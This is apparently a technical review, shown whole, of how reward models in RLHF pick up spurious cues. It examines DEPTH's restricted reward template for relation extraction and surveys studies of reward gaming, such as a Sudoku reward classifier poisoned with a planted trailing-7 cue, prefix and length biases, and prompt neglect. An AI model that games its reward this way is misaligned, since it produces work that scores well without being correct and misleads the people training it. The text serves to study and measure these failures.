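| B with a quotation | −1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| A without a quotation | −0.69 | −1.10 | −1.79 |
| B without a quotation | −1.20 | −1.10 | −2.30 |

B with a quotation gets a reward 1.28 higher than A without one, even though A is the more probable label. This is correct for the training pairs, where B is the gold label 78% of the time when it comes with a quotation and A doesn't. It becomes a problem when a policy writes the rationales, because the policy can quote the sentence whichever label it chooses. Adding a quotation raises its reward by 1.79, while switching from B to A raises it by only 0.51.

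The damage might be temporary. The highest score in the table is still A's, so once a policy learned to quote every time, it could increase its reward only by choosing better labels. Until then, the rationale term would add noise to the reward and use up some of the policy's allowed drift.

The bonus does lasting damage only if it varies between labels. If rationales for B quoted the sentence 90% of the time when B was right and 20% when it was wrong, a quotation would add 1.50 to B's score. B with a quotation would then score 0.30 and beat every version of A. Some variation like this seems likely in relation extraction, because the evidence for USED-FOR is something in the sentence, while the evidence for NO-RELATION is that something is missing. Yang and colleagues don't report how their right and wrong rationales differ, so the size of the effect in DEPTH is unknown.

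The example also shows a limit of removing artifacts by adding data. Liu and colleagues add pairs in which a response written for the prompt beats one taken from another prompt, and pairs in which two responses from other prompts tie. This discourages the reward model from rewarding features that are visible in the response alone, such as bold type. But whether a rationale quotes the sentence also depends on the prompt. Responses written for the prompt would quote its sentence more often than responses to other prompts, so the extra pairs could even increase the quotation bonus.

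### Why pairwise accuracy can't reveal spurious reward

Giving a reward model more text can't lower the best pairwise accuracy it could reach on the training distribution, because a full-text model can ignore the extra text and reproduce the scores of any restricted model.

In the example above, a restricted model always scores A higher than B, and it is right in 62.5% of the pairs that compare them. A full-text model scores B higher when B has a quotation and A doesn't, and scores A higher otherwise, so it is right in 75.5% of those pairs. The 13-point gain comes entirely from the cue that a policy could exploit. Held-out pairs made by the same procedure contain the same cue, so testing on them wouldn't expose the problem.

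Yang and colleagues argue that their reward model couldn't achieve consistently high pairwise accuracy if it relied on spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a model can achieve high accuracy by relying on spurious correlations in the preference data. The template does guarantee that their reward model can't use the rationales, but it would do so whatever the model's accuracy.

If a full-text model is less accurate on held-out pairs, the cause must be the limits of real training. A finite dataset contains cues that hold only by chance, and a large network can memorize them. Training may also stop before the model learns to ignore the extra text, or a length limit may cut off the part that matters. These practical reasons to restrict the input differ from the causal argument.

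### What the scored part must contain

The restriction is harmless only if the scored part is sufficient to judge the task. On the response side, this is true of relation extraction almost by definition, since a response is correct if and only if its label is. On the prompt side, the requirement is that

p(a | x₁, x₂) = p(a | x₁),

which means that once the reward model has x₁, the rest of the prompt gives no further information about the correct label.

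Sufficiency plausibly holds within a dataset, even though x₁ omits the relation definitions. The definitions are identical in every SciERC prompt, so they can't help distinguish one example from another. The worked examples do change, but DEPTH draws them at random. Sufficiency would fail if two datasets used the same name for different relations.

Dai and colleagues found some evidence that definitions help when labels are unfamiliar. They fine-tuned a language model on one relation dataset and tested it on another with different labels. Including the annotation guide, which defines each label, improved the model's results on the new dataset by roughly 10%. Their model wrote labels, but a reward model that judges unfamiliar labels would probably benefit for the same reason.

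Definitions can also be misleading. DEPTH's prompt for SciERC defines USED-FOR as "B is used for A" and instructs the policy to read one-directional relations from B to A. But in the example about grammars and semantic interpretation, the grammars are the first entity, and the label that Yang and colleagues accept as correct means the first entity is used for the second. If A and B stand for the first and second entities, the prompt has the direction backward. A reward model trained only on sentences and gold labels would learn the direction the annotators used, while one that also received the definition would have to learn to disregard it.

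The shortened sentence is a more serious risk to sufficiency, because what the language model removes varies from example to example. Suppose two equally common kinds of sentence become identical after shortening, and USED-FOR is correct for 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. The reward model can only learn the average, 55%, so it will favor USED-FOR for both. The policy receives the same shortened sentence, so even a perfect reward couldn't improve its choices at this stage. Only DEPTH's later review of all the labels, which uses the full sentence, could distinguish the two kinds.

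Sufficiency says nothing about false cues inside the scored part. By Bayes' rule, the restricted score is

log p(a | x₁) = log p(a) + log p(x₁ | a) − log p(x₁).

The first term is the label's base rate in the training data, which strongly favors NO-RELATION on SciERC. The second includes any wording that happens to accompany a label, such as two technical terms that often appear together in comparisons. Both cues help predict labels when new data resemble the training data, but can mislead otherwise.

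However, a policy can exploit these cues only to a limited extent, because it doesn't write the sentence it has to label. It can change the restricted score only by choosing a different label, so a bad reward model can train it to give wrong labels but not to pad, flatter or quote.

### A learned reward or an exact match

In theory, DEPTH's learned reward and the simpler alternative of matching gold labels rank labels in the same order. If a match earns 1 point and a mismatch 0, the average reward for label a is p(a | x). The learned reward is log p(a | x) plus a constant, so it increases with p(a | x).

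The two rewards space the labels differently. For three labels with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02, the gaps in average reward are 0.30 and 0.28 with exact matching, and 0.69 and 2.71 with the learned reward. The wider spacing might speed up early training, but it should hardly affect the final policy. A policy that maximizes reward minus the drift penalty multiplies its starting odds between two labels by e^(gap/β). At DEPTH's β of 0.01, and ignoring reward normalization, that factor is e³⁰ for a gap of 0.30 and e⁶⁹ for a gap of 0.69. With either reward, the policy would nearly always choose the most probable label.

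A learned reward also can't contain more information than the labels it was trained on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point about reward models in general and ask why training with them still works so well. They find the most support for the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. When it is, a simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning can limit its search to policies that score well under that model.

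This explanation gives little support to DEPTH's reward model, because choosing one of eight labels and scoring eight labels are nearly the same task. The reward model's task is easier because its input is a short form instead of a prompt full of examples. But if that makes it more accurate than the language model, a developer could have it score all eight labels and output the highest-scoring one, without days of PPO training. DEPTH would still need a language model for its later review. Yang and colleagues don't report how accurate the reward model would be as a classifier.

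The strongest argument for a learned reward is that gold labels contain errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong annotations from faults in the program that compares answers with them. Comparing two labels from a fixed list is trivial, so almost all the errors from exact matching in relation extraction come from wrong annotations. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that errors in labels lead directly to errors in reward. A wrong gold label denies reward to the correct answer and gives it to an incorrect one.

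Such errors affect several of DEPTH's datasets. TACREV exists because TACRED's annotations contained mistakes. NYT11's labels come from aligning a database of facts with newspaper articles, so a sentence can carry a label for a relation it doesn't express. If annotators mislabel 10% of some kind of sentence at random, exact matching withholds the reward for a correct answer one time in ten. A learned reward model averages over similar sentences and can score the correct label highest every time. However, it also learns systematic errors, so it can't correct them, and it introduces mistakes of its own. Policy training also averages over many examples, so a learned reward model may do more to steady training than to improve the final policy.

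DEPTH does not benefit from the ability to score unannotated sentences, because its policy trains only on annotated ones. The ability could still be valuable where annotation is expensive.

The case for partial credit is weaker for short labels than for longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing match with a graded score for how closely an answer agrees with the reference. The graded score consistently outperformed exact matching, and according to the paper it helps particularly when correct answers can vary in wording. Relation labels have only one correct wording. On mathematics problems, rules that reliably recognize equivalent answers corrected errors in the graded score.

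Exact matching works for relation extraction. Dai and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on SemEval, a general-domain dataset. The model reached 91.8% accuracy on held-out SemEval examples, slightly below the 92.4% from supervised fine-tuning. On a private dataset about mental illness that neither model had trained on, it scored 65.8%, against 49.8% for the fine-tuned model. DEPTH's F1 score on SemEval was 95.3%, but it used a model twice as large, a different test set and fewer labels, so we can't tell from these figures which reward is better. Yang and colleagues didn't include the version of DEPTH needed to compare the rewards, one trained with exact matching and otherwise unchanged. Until someone runs that comparison, exact matching is the better default where gold labels are reliable, because it takes less compute and has no learned cues for a policy to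 exploit.

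## Tests of how reward models react to text that should not matter

High accuracy on held-out pairs can't rule out spurious reward, so researchers test for it more directly by changing part of a trained reward model's input and comparing the scores before and after. Some edit the response in ways that shouldn't affect its quality, which tests for the problem that a fixed template addresses. Others remove or replace the prompt, which should change the score a great deal. These prompt edits have exposed another weakness, which a template can leave in place.

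### A planted cue in Sudoku grids

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, using Sudoku puzzles written out as text. They trained a small classifier on a million completed grids, half labeled valid and half invalid, and used its estimate of the probability that a grid was valid as the reward. They deliberately mislabeled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) as valid. All 500 ended in the digit 7, and no other grid did.

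The classifier correctly labeled 99.3% of held-out grids. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it classified every one as valid. They then trained a policy to complete partial grids, using the classifier as the reward. Soon about 85% of the policy's outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, even though the average reward was above 0.8. A model that only imitated the grids labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, completed 74.7% of grids correctly.

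The mislabeled grids were rare, but they were the only grids ending in 7, so nothing in the data contradicted the cue. A second experiment had no wrong labels. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last row of nine digits contained a repeat, so a classifier could reach 99.9% accuracy by checking that row alone. The policy learned to avoid repeats there, but 92.8% of the grids it wrote with no repeat in the last row were still invalid. Those invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.98.

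A template wouldn't have helped in either experiment, because the cue was part of the answer. Later studies test much larger reward models on ordinary prose and mostly look for cues that nobody added on purpose.

### Adding and rewriting text in the response

The simplest edit puts a sentence in front of a response. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, using upvotes to determine which comments were preferred. They then added prefixes such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the comments. The reward model built on Llama 2 7B favored a comment with "I am a woman." over the same comment without it 98.8% of the time. It favored "I am a woman." over "I am a man." 90.5% of the time.

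These win rates show only which version scored higher, so a tiny but consistent bonus could produce them. A second test showed that the bonus was large enough to change which of two different comments scored higher. When Kumar and colleagues added "I am a woman." to the worse comment, the reward model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%. Adding it to the better comment raised accuracy by 9 points. They repeated the gender tests with seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, and the prefixes changed accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points.

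Unlike most reward models, theirs receive both comments in one input and compare them. The gender test also has no neutral prefix, such as a first-person sentence about something else, so comparing a gender prefix with no prefix can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of adding any personal statement. Comparing "woman" with "man" avoids this problem because only one word changes.

A researcher has to think of a prefix before testing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose reasons why one response scored higher than another. For each reason, a second language model adds the feature it describes to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that one's score. The paper applies this procedure to three publicly available reward models.

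One of their cases resembles DEPTH's wrong labels with persuasive rationales. The prompt is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One response gives several steps of faulty algebra and the answer v = 24. The other gives only the answer v = 4, with 95% confidence. Both are wrong, but the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave the worked response 4.81 and the short one 2.39. Removing the step-by-step explanation from the worked response lowered its score by 3.59 points, and adding one to the short response raised its score by 1.31. If a template had kept only the final values, the reward model would have scored two wrong numbers without the faulty algebra.

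Formatting had a similar effect in another case. Two responses about mixing red and blue paint made the same points, one in a numbered list and the other in a chatty paragraph. The reward model FsfairX scored the list 1.14 points higher. Reorganizing the paragraph raised its score by 1.10, and making the list less organized lowered its score by 1.86. He and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate reasons that both kinds of edit supported, so the cases don't indicate how large the effects usually are.

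From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues also derived six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- using more polished wording
- repeating details from the user's prompt
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more assertive
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

For example, a more polished version of "You can expect around 70% accuracy" is "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

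Length is the best documented of these cues. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong et al., 2025) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. A correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of an edit, because longer answers may score higher for being more complete. Padding an answer without adding information is a fairer test, although a reader might reasonably dislike the padding.

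### Edits that change more than one feature

An edit can change the score for reasons the researcher did not intend. The examples in He et al. include several doubtful edits. One is meant to test the effect of answering the question before giving context. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the original response is a muddled passage that seems to say cattle have wings. The edit inserts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rises from 0.30 to 3.03. The response now begins with an answer, but it also states the correct answer clearly, which the original did not.

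A smaller error occurs in an edit to an answer about what people use for entertainment. The edit is supposed to add only a reference to the source, but it also makes the noun plural, changing "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The score rises by 1.20, and some of that may come from correcting the noun. The reverse edit, which deletes only the words "According to the statement" from a longer correct answer, lowers the score from 2.27 to 0.86.

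He and colleagues asked two language models to rate from 1 to 10 how well the edits made the intended change and preserved everything else. Additions and removals both averaged above 9, while random edits averaged between 1.8 and 4.2. One of the two models had also written the edits, but the other gave similar ratings.

Requiring the score to move as predicted in both directions rules out many accidental effects, but not a side effect that always accompanies the feature. Adding algebraic steps makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter, so the equation case can't separate a reward for steps from a reward for length.

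The test is still hard to pass. On FsfairX, only 35.6% of the reasons GPT-4o proposed passed both edits. The best explainer from He and colleagues, trained on the results of such edits, reached 48.4%. Most plausible explanations therefore failed, which is a good reason to distrust those based only on reading two responses and their scores.

Mechanical edits avoid the side effects of rewriting but can produce strange text. For example, few people giving legal advice begin by stating their gender, so how a reward model reacts to a comment that begins this way may not predict how it reacts to normal comments.

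The objection matters less for deciding whether to use a template than for choosing which words to penalize, which requires knowing whether the reward model responds to length, confidence or layout. A template discards the whole rationale, so to justify using one, a developer only has to show that replacing the rationale changes the score while the label stays the same. In relation extraction, any such change is spurious, whichever feature of the rationale caused it.

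### Which explanations people prefer

Reward models learn some cues from the people who compare responses. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 18,891 preferences from 1,819 people who compared explanations. The participants had to decide whether a short social media post was written by a person or an AI. Each explanation listed features to look for, such as informal idioms or neatly balanced sentences, without giving a verdict.

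Length had little influence unless one explanation was much longer. The longer explanation won 49.7% of comparisons when it had up to 10 extra words, 51.2% when it had 26 to 50, and 58.7% when it had more than 50. Longer explanations may also have contained more useful hints, so these win rates don't isolate the effect of length.

People's choices depended even less on whether an explanation pointed toward the right answer. Shu and colleagues examined pairs of explanations about AI-written posts, in which one explanation suggested an AI author and the other a human author. People chose the one that correctly suggested an AI author 50.8% of the time, so a reward model trained on these choices would learn almost nothing about which explanation was misleading.

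Shu and colleagues trained such a reward model and used it to train a policy that writes explanations. People preferred these explanations to ones from untrained commercial models in 62.2% of 550 comparisons, but the explanations barely improved decisions. In a randomized experiment, people who received them judged 54.0% of posts correctly, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the post. The whole gain came from human-written posts. On AI-written posts, accuracy was 44.9% with the explanations and 45.4% without them.

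The results were much better when the reward was a prediction of whether people would decide correctly after reading the explanation. Accuracy reached 63.8% overall and 60.8% on AI-written posts. Explanations can therefore be worth scoring when they are meant to help someone decide, as long as the reward measures whether they help.

### Scoring a response without its prompt

If a reward model judges whether a response suits its prompt, removing most of the prompt should make it much less accurate. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. They then masked the conversation before the reply, starting with the earliest text.

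| Share of the conversation masked | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

With the first 90% of the conversation masked, the reward model kept most of its advantage over guessing. The remaining 10% often contains the user's latest request, and Dou and colleagues found that text relevant to judging the reply tends to appear there. Some pairs of replies can also be judged with little context, since an abusive reply is worse than a polite one after almost any question. The experiment suggests that much of the earlier conversation was unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that the reward model used too little of it.

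Dou and colleagues also edited prompts by hand so that good responses no longer fit them. In the example they show, the response's score barely changed, from 2.87 to 2.95. This is more direct evidence that the score depends too little on the prompt, but it comes from a few selected cases.

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, tested another reward model trained on HH-RLHF by masking increasing amounts of the combined prompt and response, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed roughly stable until about 80% of the text was masked, then fell sharply. Zang attributes this to the network's one-way attention, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. One-way attention can't be the whole explanation, because the score comes from the last token, which can draw on the entire prompt.

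Measurements of attention are also hard to interpret. Dou and colleagues report that their reward model gives only a small share of its attention to the prompt, but most of it goes to markers at the boundaries of the text. In six of the seven groups of layers they measured, the prompt received at least as much attention as the response. Changes in the score are better evidence of which text the reward model uses.

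Another test keeps both responses and replaces their prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, using prompts drawn at random from two of the datasets it was trained on. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centered near their original values. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the pairwise loss. Almost every pair of responses in a dataset appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by recognizing the better text without using the prompt.

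They split each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. If Δ(x) is the score gap between two responses under prompt x, the prompt-free gap d is the number for which

average of σ(Δ(x) − d) = 1/2.

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce those two responses. Suppose two prompts are equally likely and the gaps under them are 2.4 and 1.6. Then the average, d, is 2.0, and the prompt contributes 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second.

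Some responses are worse whatever the question, so a large prompt-free gap can be correct. To create a case where it would be an error, Mao and colleagues took pairs from a dataset of Reddit comments and added copies with the preference reversed. Each copy's prompt ended with a request for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever justified the reversal. A small reward model trained on both versions could have fitted them by using the added request, but its prompt-free gaps came to favor the comments people had originally rejected. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone.

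Larger reward models also often misjudge off-topic responses. He and colleagues tested their three reward models on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of flawed responses that tend to mislead reward models. All three did worst in the off-topic category, with accuracies of 47%, 54% and 69%, compared with averages between 70% and 77% across the benchmark.

The results for mathematics are more complicated. Xu and colleagues tested reward models that learn whether solutions are correct, without using preference pairs. They had a small Llama model write eight solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks for one reward model that judges the whole solution and another that judges it step by step.

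| Input to the reward model | Whole-solution model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution per problem | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, both reward models kept more than 70% of the improvement. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is consistent than on whether it answers the question. However, solutions often repeat the problem's numbers and conditions, so removing the question doesn't remove all of its information. Arithmetic mistakes are also visible without the question.

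Giving these reward models the wrong question eliminated the improvement, so they did use the question. This isn't evidence of a fault, because none of the eight solutions solves the substituted problem, and even a perfect reward model would have no reason to favor the one that solved the original. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in a question, the scores changed substantially, as they should when a solution no longer fits the question.

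Pairwise training can also fail to teach a reward model which format the prompt requires. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues consider data in which every response has the requested format. For example, a pair might contain two articles or two advertisements, depending on the request. If the reward model gave articles a bonus, it would cancel out in every pair, so training would never correct it. If a policy later wrote an article when the user wanted an advertisement, the bonus would raise the article's score.

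In their example, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. A standard reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) slightly higher than an advertisement (−3.15), but the article praises a fictional product so warmly that it could almost pass for an advertisement. This example is less convincing than the argument about missing comparisons.

### Prompt neglect in a restricted reward model

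Shortening the response removes one cause of prompt neglect. A reward model trained on full responses can often recognize the better text by its wording. In DEPTH, the same two labels appear together under thousands of sentences, and the right one depends on the sentence, so no fixed ranking of the labels can fit all those pairs. Each gold label also competes with every wrong label, so a bonus for one label can't go untested the way a bonus for articles can.

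But a restricted reward model can still ignore the sentence on SciERC, where always ranking NO-RELATION first gives a pairwise accuracy of about 94%. This accuracy is high because NO-RELATION is the correct label for about nine in ten SciERC pairs, and the shortcut is right every time on those. When the correct label is USED-FOR, a reward model using the shortcut gets the comparison with NO-RELATION wrong and is at chance on the other six, so it is right in three of seven comparisons on average, or 43%. Reporting accuracy separately for each correct label would expose the shortcut.

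Replacing the sentence would be a useful second test. In relation extraction, the new sentence has its own gold label, so the correct ranking is known, whereas it is hard to say what the score gap between chat responses should be after a random prompt is substituted. If a reward model scores USED-FOR 1.2 points above NO-RELATION on a sentence that supports USED-FOR, it should score NO-RELATION higher on a sentence where the entities are unrelated. If the gaps hardly change from sentence to sentence, the model isn't using the sentence, however short its input.

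Developers can also change the training data so that the reward model needs the prompt to judge a response, as ToolRM does with random function names. For relation extraction, they could similarly replace the relation labels with arbitrary codes that change from prompt to prompt. The reward model would then need the relation definitions, which DEPTH leaves out of the scored text, so the template would have to move them there.

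A developer also can't get the benefits of restriction by trimming the input of an existing reward model. When Xu and colleagues deleted all the reasoning from solutions and left only the final answer, the scores changed more than after any other deletion. Those reward models had learned to score complete solutions and had seen nothing like a bare answer in training.

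## The experiment that trains with and without the restriction

A reward model's sensitivity to irrelevant text matters most if it makes the trained policy worse at its task. Yang and colleagues tested this on SciERC by training DEPTH with and without the restriction. Removing the restriction raised the hallucination rate from 12.6% to 31.4%. That is a large effect, but it has several possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

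### Results across eight datasets

The main results compare whole systems. Across eight datasets, DEPTH averages a hallucination rate of 7.9% and an F1 of 85.9, while the same Qwen model after ordinary RLHF averages 23.1% and 76.6. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the true cases that a system finds.

Unlike DEPTH, this baseline has no dependency information in its prompt, doesn't review its labels in a second pass, and has a reward model that presumably reads the full text. The second pass alone could account for part of the gap. Ming and colleagues added a verification step to a biomedical system without training any model, and the step reduced false relations for nearly every relation type in SemRepGS.

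Yang and colleagues' significance tests also compare whole systems, so they don't measure the effect of the restriction itself. On SciERC, DEPTH's F1 was 76.3 and ordinary RLHF's was 67.7. (One table assigns these scores to the wrong systems, but the text and the main results both match the scores given here.) Resampling the test pairs 10,000 times gave a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 10.4 points for the difference. The other test compares DEPTH with InstructUIE, an older model for information extraction, on 1,475 unrelated pairs. Only DEPTH was right on 322 of them and only InstructUIE on 138, a gap that would almost never arise by chance (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁸).

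The paper's first version, from August 2025, had no ordinary RLHF baseline. Across its six datasets, DEPTH averaged a hallucination rate of 7.0% and an F1 of 88.3. The best competitor, the method from *GPT-RE* (2023), averaged an F1 of 71.1, which is 17.2 points lower. That method prompts an older OpenAI model with worked examples similar to the sentence in question. The revision added two datasets and several baselines built on the same Qwen model, and DEPTH's lead fell to 9.3 points. The ablation results are the same in both versions.

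### What the ablation measured

Yang and colleagues removed one component of DEPTH at a time. They don't describe in detail the version without the restriction, but they report the accuracy of an unrestricted reward model, so the policy in that version presumably trained on that model's scores.

The precision and F1 in this experiment apply only to the NO-RELATION label. Precision is the share of NO-RELATION answers that were correct, and recall is the share of unrelated pairs that received that label. Recall is 100% minus the hallucination rate, so the table omits it. The last two columns convert the percentages into approximate counts, using the 1,475 unrelated and 980 related pairs in Yang and colleagues' other SciERC results.

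| Version | Precision | F1 | Hallucination rate | False relations | Missed relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DEPTH | 79.1% | 83.1 | 12.6% | 186 | 341 |
| No restriction | 66.4% | 67.5 | 31.4% | 463 | 512 |
| No dependency parsing | 71.0% | 74.4 | 21.9% | 323 | 470 |
| No second pass | 72.5% | 78.2 | 15.1% | 223 | 475 |

Removing the restriction had the largest effect, raising the hallucination rate by 18.8 points and lowering F1 by 15.6. Removing dependency parsing, which includes shortening the sentence, raised the hallucination rate by 9.3 points and lowered F1 by 8.7. Removing the second pass raised the hallucination rate by only 2.5 points and lowered F1 by 4.9. The second pass mainly recovers missed relations, so it contributes little to DEPTH's low hallucination rate on SciERC.

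When trained without the restriction, DEPTH asserted more false relations and also missed more true ones, so it had become worse at telling related pairs from unrelated ones, not just more willing to assert relations. It answered NO-RELATION for 69% of the unrelated pairs and 52% of the related ones. Its F1 on this measure was 67.5, well below the 75.1 that a system would get by always answering NO-RELATION.

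The ablated version also appears to have done worse than ordinary RLHF, which is surprising because ordinary RLHF lacks all three of DEPTH's components. Comparing the two requires knowing how F1 was calculated in the main results, where full DEPTH scored 76.3. Relation extraction studies often leave NO-RELATION out of F1. By the counts above, full DEPTH asserted a relation for about 825 pairs and was right about at most 639 of them, so its F1 under that convention would be at most 70.8. The reported 76.3 is possible only if a correct NO-RELATION counts like any other correct label, which makes F1 equal to accuracy.

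On that reading, ordinary RLHF labeled 67.7% of the test pairs correctly. The ablated version labeled at most 60.3% correctly, even if every relation it assigned to a related pair was right. Always answering NO-RELATION would score 60.1%.

Something besides the missing restriction therefore probably hurt the ablated version. Its training run may have gone badly, or the dependency descriptions may have made the full prompt too long for the reward model. The two sets of results may also come from different evaluation procedures. In any of these cases, the 18.8-point increase would be a poor estimate of how much a template would help an ordinary RLHF system. DEPTH's three components together improved accuracy on SciERC by 8.6 points over ordinary RLHF.

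### Reward model accuracy

The restricted reward model also had higher pairwise accuracy, at about 97.1%. The unrestricted model's accuracy leveled off at 92.8%, 4.3 points lower.

If the seven pairs from each SciERC example are sampled evenly, an error rate of 2.9% means that an average of 0.20 wrong labels per example score higher than the gold label, compared with 0.50 at an error rate of 7.2%. A policy trained on the less accurate scores would more often earn its highest reward for a wrong label.

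By the same arithmetic, a wrong label outranks the gold label in at most 20% of the examples, so the restricted reward model would be correct on at least 80% of them if it were used as a classifier that picks the highest-scoring label. That is above DEPTH's final accuracy of 76.3%, although the two figures come from different data.

Yang and colleagues cite an average pairwise accuracy of 98.9% across the eight datasets as evidence that spurious correlations don't drive the scores, but imbalanced labels can also raise accuracy.

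The shortcut of always ranking NO-RELATION first and guessing among the other labels wins every comparison for unrelated pairs and an average of three in seven for related ones. If a share q of the examples are unrelated, its pairwise accuracy is

q + (1 − q) × 3/7.

In Yang and colleagues' dataset table, q is 90.2%, so the shortcut's accuracy is 0.902 + 0.098 × 3/7, or 94.4%. The restricted reward model would be only 2.7 points more accurate than the shortcut, and the unrestricted one would be less accurate.

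But the figure of 90.2% conflicts with other evidence. It probably came from *GPT-RE*, which lists the same SciERC split sizes and reports that 90.16% of pairs are unrelated. The test set has 1,475 unrelated pairs and 980 related ones, so only 60.1% of its pairs are unrelated. *Multi-Task Identification of Entities, Relations, and Coreference for Scientific Knowledge Graph Construction*, the 2018 paper by Luan, He and colleagues that introduced SciERC, reports 4,716 annotated relations. If each accounts for one of the 22,993 entity pairs in Yang and colleagues' table, 79.5% of the pairs are unrelated.

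| Basis for the estimate | Unrelated share | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' dataset table | 90.2% | 94.4% |
| Relations annotated by Luan and colleagues | 79.5% | 88.3% |
| Yang and colleagues' test counts | 60.1% | 77.2% |

The ablation results rule out the highest unrelated share, 90.2%, for the test set. At that share, only about 401 of the 4,088 pairs would be related, so DEPTH could wrongly answer NO-RELATION at most about 401 times. With its recall of 87.4% on NO-RELATION, its precision would have to be at least 88.9%, but Yang and colleagues report 79.1%. The reward models were trained on different data, where the unrelated share could still be 90.2%.

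These calculations assume that NO-RELATION appears as a wrong label when another label is correct. Yang and colleagues pair the gold label with every other label in a set of relation types, but their prompts include NO-RELATION in that set and their error analysis excludes it. If NO-RELATION were never the rejected label in a preference pair, the reward model would not learn to score it below any other label, and PPO would push the policy toward giving that answer every time. DEPTH's policy still predicted relations for about two-thirds of the related pairs, so the assumption is probably correct.

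It is also unclear how much of the accuracy reflects performance on new examples. Yang and colleagues plotted accuracy during training and merged the datasets' development sets into the training data, so they may not have held out any pairs. The model trains on each preference pair only once, but up to seven pairs share the same sentence and gold label, so by the later steps it has probably already seen the correct answer for many sentences.

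*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that even high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a well-aligned policy. Accuracy on unfamiliar data may be a better predictor of policy quality. In the simulated robot tasks of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), it correlated at 0.92 with the success of the resulting policies. Those tasks tested whether reward models had learned misleading features, so the correlation may be weaker elsewhere.

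### Other explanations for the gap

The drop in reward model accuracy doesn't fit well with Yang and colleagues' explanation. A useful cue in the rationales shouldn't lower accuracy on the training data, and it would cause harm only once the policy exploited it. But the unrestricted model was already less accurate during its own training, which suggests that it had trouble learning from the long input.

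The limit of 1,024 tokens is one possible reason. The full prompt probably exceeds it, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they raised the limit for the ablation. If the software cut text from the end, it would remove the answer first, leaving identical inputs for the preferred and rejected responses. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a similar fault, in which some tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) cut off the last tokens of a response, so the reward model couldn't find where to compute the score.

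The unrestricted model's accuracy of 92.8% shows that most answers reached the reward model, but losing a few could explain the whole drop. If 9% of the pairs lost their answers, and the unrestricted model was right on half of those by chance and matched the restricted model's 97.1% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be about 92.9%. Cutting text from the beginning would do much less harm, because it would mostly remove definitions and worked examples that the template discards anyway.

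Prompt length could also be a problem during PPO. The policy's prompt can be four times as long as the longest input in reward model training. If the reward model received the whole prompt, many of its inputs would be longer than any it had trained on.

A mismatch in the responses could also have caused the damage, since the preference pairs contain rationales and many of the policy's answers probably don't. If so, Yang and colleagues could have avoided it by leaving the rationales out of the preference pairs, without restricting the prompt.

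Chance variation in the test data can't explain the gap, because the margin of error for the difference in hallucination rates is only about three points with 1,475 unrelated pairs. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs for the ablation.

Some evidence suggests that the restricted result is stable. DEPTH's hallucination rate on SciERC was 12.9% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 11.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one, both close to Qwen's 12.6%. Training one Qwen model on both SciERC and FOBIE, a dataset of sentences from biology papers, lowered the SciERC rate to 7.1%. But precision also fell, from 79.1% to 70.4%, so this model answered NO-RELATION more readily without getting better at recognizing unrelated pairs. The unrestricted version has no comparable set of runs, and its accuracy was so close to that of always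 answering NO-RELATION that the run may well have failed.

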